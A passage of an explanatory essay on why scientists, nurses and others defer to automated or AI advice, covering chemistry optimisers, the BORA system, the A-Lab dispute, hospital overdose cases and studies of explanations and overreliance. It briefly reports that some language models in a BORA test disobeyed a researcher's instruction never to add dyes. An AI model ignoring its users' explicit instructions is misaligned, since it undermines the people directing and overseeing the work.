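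The 2019 experiment also had no comparison run in which 10 of the algorithm's 20 suggestions were picked at random. Duros and colleagues had to alter the algorithm to make it produce 20, so the better results may have come from the chemists' judgement or from the longer list alone.

The 2019 teams covered a volume of crystal-forming conditions about 36% larger than the algorithm covered alone, even though one might expect chemists to pick familiar-looking suggestions and drop surprising ones. In the earlier study, according to ChemistryViews' *A Variety of Polyoxometalates*, the algorithm found crystal-forming conditions that intuition alone wouldn't have suggested. The chemists in the 2019 teams used rules of thumb, such as watching the ratio of two metals, but they could pick only from the algorithm's suggestions, which limited how far they could favor familiar conditions.

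Savage and del Rio Chanona developed a method for building such lists from options that all have a high expected improvement but differ enough to give an expert a real choice. In their tests, even a simulated user with no knowledge of the problem did about as well as ordinary Bayesian optimisation. They also cite a 2023 study of a chip-making process in which experts helped most at the start of the search. The experts tended to change only one or two variables at a time, which may have slowed progress later.

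A chemist who doubts a suggested experiment can skip it and keep the project moving if the software offers a list, but if it offers only one experiment, she has to run it or refuse. Skipping a suggestion does little harm if the other options are nearly as good, but it doesn't help if they all share the same fault. Duros's chemists had to reject half of the list whether they doubted it or not, so their choices can't show how often chemists would reject a suggestion unprompted.

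In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student there. The paper claimed that materials scientists who were good at judging AI suggestions gained the most from them, but it can't serve as evidence for or against that claim.

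### Suggestions that come with reasons

A language model can supply the chemical reasons that Bayesian optimisation leaves out. *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built by the Liverpool group that combines the two. Bayesian optimisation runs by itself as long as it makes progress. If it stalls and the statistical model is very uncertain, the language model proposes its own experiments. If the statistical model is only moderately uncertain, the language model picks from the optimiser's candidates.

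Each of the language model's proposals has a name, a rationale and a confidence level. The 2025 paper claims that these details encourage users to engage, but it reports no test of that, and it leaves user overrides to future work.

In the 2026 study, the group tested newer language models on a simulation of the hydrogen experiment, built from laboratory data. The best possible mixture produced 28.37 units of hydrogen. After 25 experiments, plain Bayesian optimisation had found a mixture producing 0.6 units on average, while BORA with OpenAI's o3 model had reached 10.5. After 150 experiments, the averages were 11.6 for plain Bayesian optimisation and 25.3 for BORA. Other versions of Bayesian optimisation might do better, and the simulation had no measurement noise.

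The early difference could matter a good deal for trust. A chemist who had made 25 mixtures by hand and got almost no hydrogen might well stop following the algorithm's suggestions. So a system like BORA could gain chemists' trust through good results before they read any of its reasons. To test whether written reasons increase trust, a study would have to give everyone equally good suggestions and vary only the reasons.

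Some of the reasons were also wrong. In one run, GPT-5 predicted that a dye would help the catalyst absorb more of the light, but the dyes reduced hydrogen production. GPT-5 later concluded, also wrongly, that adding a base was harmful. The run ended at 12.77, about half of GPT-5's average.

An expert would probably have agreed with the explanation about dyes. The Liverpool group had listed dyes as ingredients because its earlier research had shown that they could help in related systems. Cissé and colleagues note that many papers report successes with dyes, while only one, their own, reports that these three fail in this reaction. The explanation was reasonable given most of the literature, and a chemist would have needed that one paper or the experiment itself to know it was wrong.

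A good result can also make a wrong rationale seem right. In another run, o3 replaced one surfactant (a soap-like additive) with another as a stabiliser, and hydrogen production rose. But both surfactants were harmful, and the new one was just less harmful. A chemist who saw the increase would reasonably have concluded that the new additive helped, and might have trusted the next rationale a little more.

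Scientists also might not read everything the model writes. In one 150-experiment run, the language model produced 149 separate hypotheses. When the researchers gave GPT-5 their 2020 paper on the reaction, it started faster but finished worse, at 21.8 instead of 25.1. They suspect that it avoided salt because the paper had played down salt's benefits, but they could only speculate, even after going through the logs of 40 runs. Someone mixing chemicals by hand would have far less time to work out where the reasoning went wrong.

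That result also suggests that a language model's reasons may steer it towards conventional experiments. Cissé and colleagues write that the models may explore too little and rely too much on earlier literature. A chemist would find such suggestions easier to accept than the optimiser's strange ones, partly because she has read the same papers. But she would see fewer of the unconventional steps that turn out to be right.

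If a chemist objects, the system may not change its plan. The researchers instructed several models never to add dyes. GPT-5 followed the instruction in all ten runs at each of two settings, but o3 followed it in only two of ten and the smaller o4-mini in none. Newer models have since replaced all of these and probably follow instructions more reliably. Following a chemist's advice can also make results worse, because chemists make mistakes too. One set of mostly good hints advised using more than 4 milligrams of catalyst, when the best amount was exactly 4. BORA found the best mixture in 2 of 20 runs with these hints and in 4 of 20 without them, though the numbers are too small to be sure that the bad hint caused the difference.

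No chemist judged or carried out any of these suggestions, so the BORA studies can't show whether written reasons turn aversion into appreciation. Written reasons probably would help, because a chemist can evaluate them in her own terms. But the dye explanation shows that they could increase her trust in a wrong suggestion as easily as in a right one.

Surveys suggest that scientists can use AI more while also worrying about it more. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands in labs*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) cite a survey by the publisher Wiley in which the share of researchers using AI rose from 45% in 2024 to 62% in 2025, while the share worried about AI making things up rose from 51% to 64%. They interpret this as a maturing, practical caution. That may be right, but the pilots in the false-fire trial also held sensible views about warnings,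 and nearly all shut down the engine anyway.

da Silva and colleagues also cite the research on algorithm appreciation as evidence that people trust machines too much. This goes further than Logg's findings, since the professionals who discounted the algorithm's advice became less accurate. Whether appreciation is a mistake depends on how good the advice is.

### When software also interprets the result

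The dispute over the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is about trusting software to interpret experimental results. In 2023, the A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks, a success rate of 71%. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from how they scattered X-rays.

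The chemists Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton reanalysed the results with colleagues and concluded that none of the compounds was new. The software had looked for predicted compounds with ordered atoms. The critics argued that many of the powders were probably known compounds in which different elements are randomly distributed over the same positions, which can produce a similar X-ray pattern.

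According to an opinion piece in Chemistry World, one of the A-Lab authors acknowledged in reply that people would have done a better job of identifying the materials. The authors also stressed that they hadn't meant the A-Lab to replace materials discovery with AI agents, and that "a human in the loop is still required." According to da Silva and colleagues, *Nature*, which published the original paper, eventually issued a formal correction in which the authors acknowledged its limitations.

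da Silva and colleagues treat the A-Lab as a warning and then praise a 2023 paper by Szymanski and others as a model of human oversight. That paper has nearly the same title as the disputed one and shares its first authors, so it appears to describe the same work. If so, an article about the need for careful checking has used one project as both its bad example and its good one.

Robots did the bench work in the A-Lab case, so it isn't an example of a scientist carrying out a bad instruction. The people who might have caught the problem were the authors and reviewers, and it is unclear how closely any of them examined the X-ray patterns before publication. They may not have noticed anything odd, or they may have had doubts and deferred to the software.

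A scientist at the bench sees how the experiment turns out, unlike a pilot or a doctor in a simulated task. The case does weaken this advantage, because if software interprets the measurement, she may see only the word "success". The error can also spread, because an algorithm that receives a false success will suggest more experiments like it.

Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues (2022), in *More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties by adding humans into the loop*, tested a remedy in simulation. Perovskites are materials used in some solar cells, and an optimiser searched for the perovskite film composition that would best withstand heat, humidity and light. Some compositions produced poor films whose stability measurements looked excellent but were invalid, and the optimiser alone often settled on one of these compositions.

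In another version, the program occasionally requested a human opinion on a film's quality, mostly where the stability measurements changed sharply from one composition to the next. It did this for only 5% of the samples on average. After 15 rounds, this version was closer to the true best composition than the optimiser alone was after 100. The opinions came from a statistical model based on grades that the researchers had given to photographs of real films, so the test didn't account for human fatigue or unanswered requests.

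## From private doubt to refusing or stopping an experiment

In the solar-cell simulation by Tiihonen and colleagues, the program requested a human opinion when it needed one. A scientist carrying out a finished plan usually gets no such request, so she has to raise any doubts about a step herself, and she may have sensible reasons not to.

The scientist finds it odd that the plan calls for drying a wax sample above the wax's melting point, but the planner may have used information she doesn't have. Suppose that 1% of the steps she is given are wrong, and that 80% of the wrong steps and 5% of the right ones look odd to her. In 1,000 steps, about 8 wrong steps and 50 right ones will look odd. An odd-looking step therefore has only a 14% chance of being wrong, and she is right to think that the plan is probably sound.

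She may still have good reason to ask. If a five-minute question would settle the matter, asking saves time on average whenever a wrong step would waste more than about 36 minutes. But six out of seven of her questions will turn out to be unnecessary, and a busy supervisor may remember those better than the one that saved a sample.

She also has less information for judging the instructions if nobody has told her what the experiment is for. If she knew that a colleague was going to examine the surface of the wax, she would see that melting it would ruin the sample. If she doesn't know, she can think of an innocent purpose for almost any instruction.

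The mistake may not feel like hers, either, since someone else chose the temperature and perhaps a third person approved it. In Skitka's simulator, students who felt the panel let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong directions. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if computer systems weaken people's sense of moral agency. Her examples are mainly military, but a printed plan could easily weaken a technician's sense of moral agency too.

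### Nurses and a telephoned overdose

In the best-known experiment on this problem, which Charles Hofling and colleagues reported in 1966, a stranger ordered 22 hospital nurses to give an excessive dose of a drug. The nurses didn't know they were in a study.

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes a study in which a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned each nurse on night duty and asked for a patient to be given 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. The nurses had never met him, the drug wasn't on the ward's stock list, and hospital rules didn't allow them to give medication on a telephone order. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived. The drug was actually a sugar pill. All but one of the nurses set out to give it before an observer stopped them.

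The interviews afterwards are more informative than the total because they show how many nurses noticed the problem. About half of the 21 nurses who complied had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. If the nurse who refused had also noticed, then roughly half of the 22 noticed, and only one of those eleven or twelve refused. If all 22 had noticed and had refused at the same rate, about two would have refused instead of one.

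These numbers are small, and nurses who had just learned what they had nearly done may have found it easier to say they hadn't noticed. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Breaking the rule was so common that a telephone order didn't seem like a warning sign.

Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses elsewhere, and 31 said they would not give the drug. Most of this group were students with nothing at stake, so the comparison is only a rough measure of the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. It is still consistent with the pilots' answers about engine fires.

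In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result. They telephoned 18 nurses, posing as a physician the nurses knew, and ordered an overdose of Valium, a familiar sedative. The nurses could consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give the dose.

Chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 21 of 22 to 2 of 18, but three conditions changed at once, and a decade had passed. The physician's name probably wasn't the main reason. Hofling's nurses could have refused because they didn't know the caller, while Rank and Jacobson's nurses didn't have that excuse and mostly refused anyway. But a known doctor may be easier to ring back. The other two changes were the familiar drug and the colleagues. A nurse who gives Valium regularly can recognise an excessive dose herself, and a colleague can tell her that she isn't being foolish.

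A laboratory technician making up a common salt solution with two colleagues in the room is in much the same position as the nurses with Valium, while someone working alone in the evening with a reagent she has never used is closer to the nurses with Astroten. If laboratories use AI mostly to try things they haven't done before, more of their staff will be in the position of the Astroten nurses.

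### Strange requests from robots

A doctor can make a nurse's life difficult. A robot can't, but people often do what it asks.

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, studied 40 participants in a home with a companion robot that made some odd requests, such as pouring orange juice on a plant. For some participants the robot worked properly, and for others it moved and spoke in obviously faulty ways. Twenty-seven people poured the juice. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but complied with it about as often as with the working one. The kind of request, including whether its effects could be undone, had more influence on compliance.

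None of the participants cited the robot's authority as a reason for complying. They may have complied out of politeness to the experimenters, who had clearly arranged the visit, and thought this mattered more than a spoiled plant. The finding about irreversible requests is encouraging for laboratories, since a scientist may hesitate longer before thawing her only sample than before mixing a solution she can easily remake.

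In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested people in what seemed to be a real emergency. A robot led each volunteer to a meeting room, and for half of them it first took a wrong turn and wandered about. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and the fire alarm went off. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, away from the door they had come in through, and all 26 volunteers followed it.

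Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* quotes Robinette as saying in a statement, "We absolutely didn't expect this." The team suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of an emergency. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that made mistakes. Discover's *Should Humans Trust Robots* quotes Alan Wagner, another member of the team, as saying that people seem to believe such robots "know more about the world than they really do".

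A volunteer who saw smoke might reasonably have followed the robot, guessing that a machine labelled as an emergency guide was connected to the building's alarms, and the exit it indicated could have been the safer one. The volunteers' behaviour is harder to defend in a few additional trials, where the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out and most people still didn't leave by the door they had used to enter.

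Robinette's volunteers who had seen the robot make mistakes showed no sign of algorithm aversion. This may be because people in the aversion experiments could choose a human forecaster instead, while nobody asked Robinette's volunteers whether they wanted a robot guide. A technician who is handed a plan may likewise complain about it but still follow it.

These robots also couldn't discuss their instructions, so the findings are better evidence of how strongly a machine's order influences people than of how people respond to an AI that can answer questions.

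### Thirty-eight and a half tablets

In 2013, a 16-year-old, Pablo Garcia, went into a children's hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, for a routine bowel examination. He was supposed to take one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, but took 38½. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. Robert Wachter, a physician at the same university, investigated the case for his book *The Digital Doctor*.

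The error began with an attempt to correct the order. In *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber reports that the pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change the dose in her original order to 160 milligrams. She typed 160, but the software kept the unit from her first order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the new order was for 160 milligrams per kilogram. Each tablet contained 160 milligrams, so the order called for one tablet per kilogram of the boy's weight, which must have been about 38.5 kilograms.

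The order then passed through several hands.

| Who or what handled it | What could have stopped it | Why it went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering software | A firm limit on the dose | It kept the old unit, and clinicians often overrode its alerts |
| Resident | Reading the unit next to the number | She thought she had entered the total dose |
| Pharmacist | Comparing the new order with the dose requested | Probably because the expected number, 160, had come back |
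| Dispensing robot | A person checking what it packed | The hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check on the robot |
| Nurse | Asking the head nurse or the pharmacy | The head nurse was busy, and the barcode matched the order |
| Patient | Asking why there were so many tablets | His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills |

The accounts cited here don't give the pharmacist's reason, so any explanation is a guess. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015) reports that the record system had numerous alerts for such errors, but that clinicians often overrode them. If most alerts are about trivial problems, clicking past them becomes routine, even when one warns of a 39-fold overdose.

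The robot could pack 38 tablets as easily as one. Rough Type, the blog of the technology writer Nicholas Carr, quotes a hospital pharmacist who explained that there was no longer a check because the robot was expensive and "so accurate". It did pack exactly what the order specified. Skeptical Scalpel (2015), a physician writing under a pseudonym, thinks in *The downsides of automating health care* that a person counting out the pills would probably have asked about them.

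GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose, which it rounds to 39 pills, seemed like a lot to the nurse, Brooke Levitt. She thought of checking with the head nurse, but decided against it because that nurse was busy. When she scanned the first pill, the system confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was on some kind of research programme, and gave him the pills.

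Levitt noticed the problem and came close to asking about it, so the medical news site MDedge is not quite right to say that the staff carried out the order because the record told them to. The barcode scan seems to have ended her doubt, although it could only show that the pills matched the order, not that the order was right. Laboratories have similar checks. If someone doubts an amount in an AI-generated plan, finding the same amount on a label printed from that plan doesn't show whether the amount is right.

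Her guess about research should also worry people who run laboratories. An unusual trial is a rather far-fetched explanation for a strange dose on a hospital ward, but laboratory scientists could excuse any strange step this way, because all their work is research.

Carr argues that the sealed, barcoded package "pretty much guaranteed" that the nurse, Levitt, would reject her own doubts. One case is too little to support that claim, and Rank and Jacobson's study suggests that she might have refused if a colleague had been free to talk. She knew Septra, as the nurses in that study knew Valium, and this may have been enough to make her uneasy. But she was also a float nurse on an unfamiliar ward, with nobody convenient to ask.

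Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology because "we've gotten so used to it being righter than we are". CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a similar failure elsewhere. A pharmacist received a warning that a dose of a heart drug exceeded the daily maximum. Hospital policy required the pharmacist to call the prescriber, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without calling, and a nurse recorded giving the patient ten times the intended dose.

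Both cases are known because they ended badly. When a nurse calls the pharmacy and gets the order changed, the case is rarely written about, so these two can't show how often people stop such errors. The San Francisco case does show that a correction can introduce a worse mistake than the one it fixes. If a scientist questions a step and the AI revises the plan, she needs to read the new version as carefully as the old one.

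### Challenging a supervisor

A junior scientist who stops an experiment may have to justify herself to the person who hired her. Direct evidence on how often junior researchers challenge a supervisor's protocol is much more limited than the evidence from hospitals, although surveys suggest the pressure exists. In a 2013 survey at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, Mobley and colleagues found that almost a third of trainees had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis even when the data didn't support it. That pressure concerns conclusions rather than protocols, but a trainee who can't comfortably report an unwelcome result probably finds it hard to refuse an experiment.

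Simulated emergencies give a better idea of what trainees and teams do. Simply Psychology describes a 2020 study by Delaloye and colleagues in which 48 teams treated a simulated child whose heart needed urgent care. An actor playing a senior physician ordered the wrong drug, and half of the teams followed the order. Teams were more likely to follow it if their members were poor at challenging one another or if the actor behaved more hierarchically.

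In a 2022 study by Violato and colleagues, 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine watched an actor playing a senior anaesthetist repeatedly fail to get a breathing tube into a mannequin. Thirty-eight of them (64%) directly challenged him. That rate is higher than in most of the experiments on following orders, but the students could see the failure happening and didn't have to refuse anything. A scientist who reads a doubtful step in an AI's plan has to object before anything has gone wrong.

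Reviews consistently find that hierarchy discourages people from speaking up. One, by Morrow and colleagues in 2016, combined 11 interview-based studies of 504 healthcare workers. Such studies rely mostly on self-reports, and someone who stayed silent may blame the hierarchy rather than admit they were unsure.

AI planning could make it harder for a technician to tell whether objecting to a plan means criticising their supervisor. Objecting should be easier when an AI wrote the plan than when the supervisor did, because the objection is less personal. But if the supervisor paid for the system, or told a funder how well it is working, a complaint about the plan is still a criticism of the supervisor's judgement.

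### Making people answerable for the result

Laboratories could try to reduce deference to AI by making each person answerable for the work she carries out. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, describes a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass in which nurses who had refused inappropriate orders felt more personally responsible than those who had complied. Feeling responsible may have led nurses to refuse, but those who complied also had a motive to decide later that the doctor was responsible.

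By assigning responsibility, experiments can show whether it causes people to make fewer errors. In a study published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some students in a flight simulator accountable for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who weren't.

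When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional airline pilots, however, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did check the automation more, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same pattern for both students and pilots. But feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both. Imposing accountability may also add little for pilots because they already answer for their flying every working day. Scientists are probably somewhere between students and pilots, since a technician may answer for her technique but not for the design of the experiment.

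*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated task of telling friends from enemies, with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, but holding them accountable removed the difference. Accountability may help less with an AI planner that is rarely wrong, because people would have far fewer chances to catch its errors than with an aid that is wrong 40% of the time.

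Reviewing the wider research, Lerner (2003) concludes that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect or make it worse. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock had identified one important condition in 1999. People who know what their audience wants to hear tend to agree with it instead of thinking harder. A technician who has to explain her decisions to a laboratory head who is enthusiastic about the AI planner will probably learn to justify following its plans.

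Whether she speaks up also depends on what she has to explain. If the laboratory asks for reasons only when an experiment is late, she is safest running every step. Suppose she thinks there is a 14% chance that a step is wrong, as in the wax example, and that the mistake would waste a colleague's whole week. She should ask about it. But if she gets the blame for delays and the AI gets the blame for bad plans, asking can only hurt her.

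### Asking an AI about its own plan

Some of this pressure disappears if the planner is an AI that the scientist can question directly. It won't get annoyed or think less of her for asking the same thing twice. It is also available at night, when Hofling's nurses had nobody to consult. A technician who would never ask a professor whether he really meant 90 grams might well ask a language model. In the Red Queen Bio project, the rules allowed no human input except clarifying questions.

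Simple misunderstandings are the easiest to fix by asking the AI. If the scientist asks why the wax must be heated above its melting point, the AI may answer that the next step needs a smooth surface, or that it confused two kinds of wax, and either answer helps her. She can also ask what the experiment is for, since not knowing is one reason to let an odd step pass.

But asking an AI whether its own plan is right isn't an independent check. Suppose, using invented figures, that when a scientist questions a step, the AI defends 95% of its right steps and 70% of its wrong ones. A step that had a 14% chance of being wrong before she asked still has an 11% chance after the AI defends it. If the AI backs down instead, the chance rises to only about 49%, because the AI also abandons some right steps under questioning. She may feel much more certain after the conversation than these numbers justify.

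A scientist who doubts a step can also raise it privately with the AI instead of with a colleague. A colleague might know that the oven runs hot or that someone tried the same thing last year. If the AI reassures the scientist and she carries on, nobody else in the laboratory learns that the step looked wrong to her.

Even if asking the AI was easy, stopping the experiment is still awkward. The AI can withdraw a step, but it usually can't give a technician permission to leave expensive equipment idle or throw away a colleague's cells. To get permission, she has to interrupt a person, who may be as busy as the head nurse was in San Francisco.

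## How explanations change whether people accept wrong advice

An AI can write a reason next to each step of its plan, so the scientist doesn't have to interrupt anyone to find out what the step is for. In several experiments, however, people accepted wrong advice more often when it came with reasons. A laboratory might expect the opposite, because a bad step ought to be harder to justify than a good one. Most of the participants in these experiments were laypeople answering questions on a screen, and none was carrying out a laboratory plan.

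### Why average accuracy misleads

As an invented example, suppose 95% of an AI's plans are right. Suppose also that scientists accept 60% of its plans when it gives no explanation and 80% when it gives one, and that they accept right and wrong plans equally often.

| Out of 1,000 plans | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right plans accepted | 570 | 760 |
| Right plans refused | 380 | 190 |
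| Wrong plans stopped | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong plans carried out | 30 | 40 |
| Correct decisions | 59% | 77% |
| Share of wrong plans stopped | 40% | 20% |

The scientists stopped half as many wrong plans when they were given explanations, but a study that measured only correct decisions would show a large benefit. They accepted right and wrong plans at the same rate in both columns, so their ability to tell them apart (sensitivity, or d′) was zero with or without explanations. The explanations only made them more willing to accept plans. If they accepted every plan, they would decide correctly 95% of the time but stop no wrong plans.

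The explanation may still be worth giving. With it, scientists accept 190 more right plans and 10 more wrong ones, so it helps overall unless carrying out a wrong plan does more than 19 times as much harm as refusing a right one. A wrong plan that wastes an afternoon probably doesn't do that much harm, but one that injures someone would. The gain also depends on how often the AI is right. If only half of its plans were right, scientists would decide correctly 50% of the time with or without the explanation.

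When an AI is more accurate than the people it advises, anything that makes them more compliant tends to raise their scores, so a higher score doesn't show that they have learned when to doubt the AI. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies of people working with an AI that explained itself, and in all eight the AI would have done better alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time without help and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* is an extreme case, because it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

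To find out whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to compare how often people accept wrong advice with and without an explanation.

### An empty reason at a copying machine

A well-known experiment suggests that people respond to the mere presence of a reason. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), an experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a library copier in New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

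| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 9 of 15 (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Big favour | 6 of 25 (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for big ones. Popular accounts often leave out the result for big favours. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024) gives examples from a business book and a paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

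Gelman, a statistician, also thinks the data are too noisy to rely on. The gap between 60% and 93% is a difference of five people, and it is only a little over twice its standard error. The evidence for a difference between big and small favours is weaker still. One of the two experimenters also knew what the study was supposed to find, which is another reason for caution.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports similar experiments at copying machines that did not get the same result. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were evidently listening to the reason. Folkes changed the wording of the requests, so the experiments weren't an exact repetition. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

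If the original pattern is real, a technician would pay attention to the reason for a step that takes her a day, but might accept the reason for a two-minute step without thinking about it. This would be a poor way to divide her attention, because Langer's big favours were inconvenient rather than dangerous, and a mistake as quick as pouring the wrong liquid into a flask can be dangerous.

### Explanations for an AI that is no better than the reader

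Bansal's group avoided the problem with the earlier studies by choosing questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate, so nobody could do especially well by always agreeing with the AI. The team recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test.

Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was usually a few highlighted words or phrases that supported the answer. For logic questions, it was a sentence or two of argument. The team took the arguments for correct answers from a test-preparation book and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone.

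On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%. Adding an explanation left accuracy almost unchanged, at 88%, because it made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations had a similar effect on the logic questions. In one version, the AI also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall.

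The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation for its answer did about 5 points better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were mostly on reviews that people found easy. Participants learned after every answer whether they were right, so they may have noticed some obvious mistakes and started to ignore the AI. A scientist carrying out an AI's experimental plan rarely gets feedback that quickly.

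### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's explanation against the benefit. If checking takes as much effort as solving the problem, people often don't bother. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than solving the problem unaided.

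The team tested this by asking online participants which of four exits could be reached from the start of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right for 80% of the mazes, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line carefully could find the mistake.

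The highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit on small and medium-sized mazes, but it reduced wrong acceptances on the largest ones, which had 50 squares on each side. Following a coloured line is fairly easy compared with the tedious work of solving a maze that size. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent, which supports the view that they were weighing effort against reward.

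Writing the same route out in words ("left, up, right, up") did no better than giving no explanation. It contained the same mistake, but the reader had to translate every word into a move on the maze to find it. An AI's reasons for a laboratory step are also usually written in words. If a paragraph says that a solution is concentrated enough because of the amounts added in three earlier steps, the scientist can check this only by looking up those amounts and redoing the calculation.

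In a small follow-up, the team changed the colour of the route from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. They probably faced three wrong suggestions each, which makes the result 0 out of 45, but a true rate of about 6% could have produced that. The method would also be hard to copy in a laboratory, because the researchers knew where the mistake was and could mark it, while an AI that knew where its plan went wrong would presumably fix it.

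### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write a reason for almost anything, and people may not be able to tell its good reasons from its bad ones. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. The questions were difficult, and most of the people had no special knowledge of the subjects.

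The team measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, scored about 75% to 78%. The explanations therefore mostly left out the information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

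A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. Some people read a long one, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model. Others read a short one, or just a statement like "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]" with no reasons. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons, a difference that could be due to chance.

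People were less confident when the model wrote "I am not sure", and the team calculated that they would judge answers better if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But their own answers wouldn't have improved. When participants rejected the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, the answer they chose instead was right 33% of the time, while the model's was right 39% of the time. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently.

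Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared the effects of explanations and links to sources. They gave 308 laypeople factual questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no. Each question came with an answer from an AI that was right half the time. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both.

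| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often agreed with wrong answers even without an explanation, because the team had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones, which is what scientists would want from a justification.

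Kim and colleagues point out that the format that gives people the highest average accuracy depends on how accurate the AI is. In their experiment, people who saw only links got the most questions right, about 53%. If people agreed at the same rates with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would do best with an explanation and links, getting 77% right, compared with 71% for links alone. But they would reject only 23% of the wrong answers, compared with 32% for links alone, so a laboratory that chose the format with the higher average would again stop fewer errors.

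The explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came alone, 65% of participants said they were likely to ask one, compared with 28% when it came with an explanation. In a laboratory, this might do more harm than the small rise in agreement. A scientist who finds a step odd can usually ask about it before deciding anything, but she may not feel the need if an explanation seems to have answered her question.

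Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but didn't open them. Some of this difference may come from the kind of person who opens links. Most of those who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were mostly accurate. The medical students who had a drug reference one click away did something similar.

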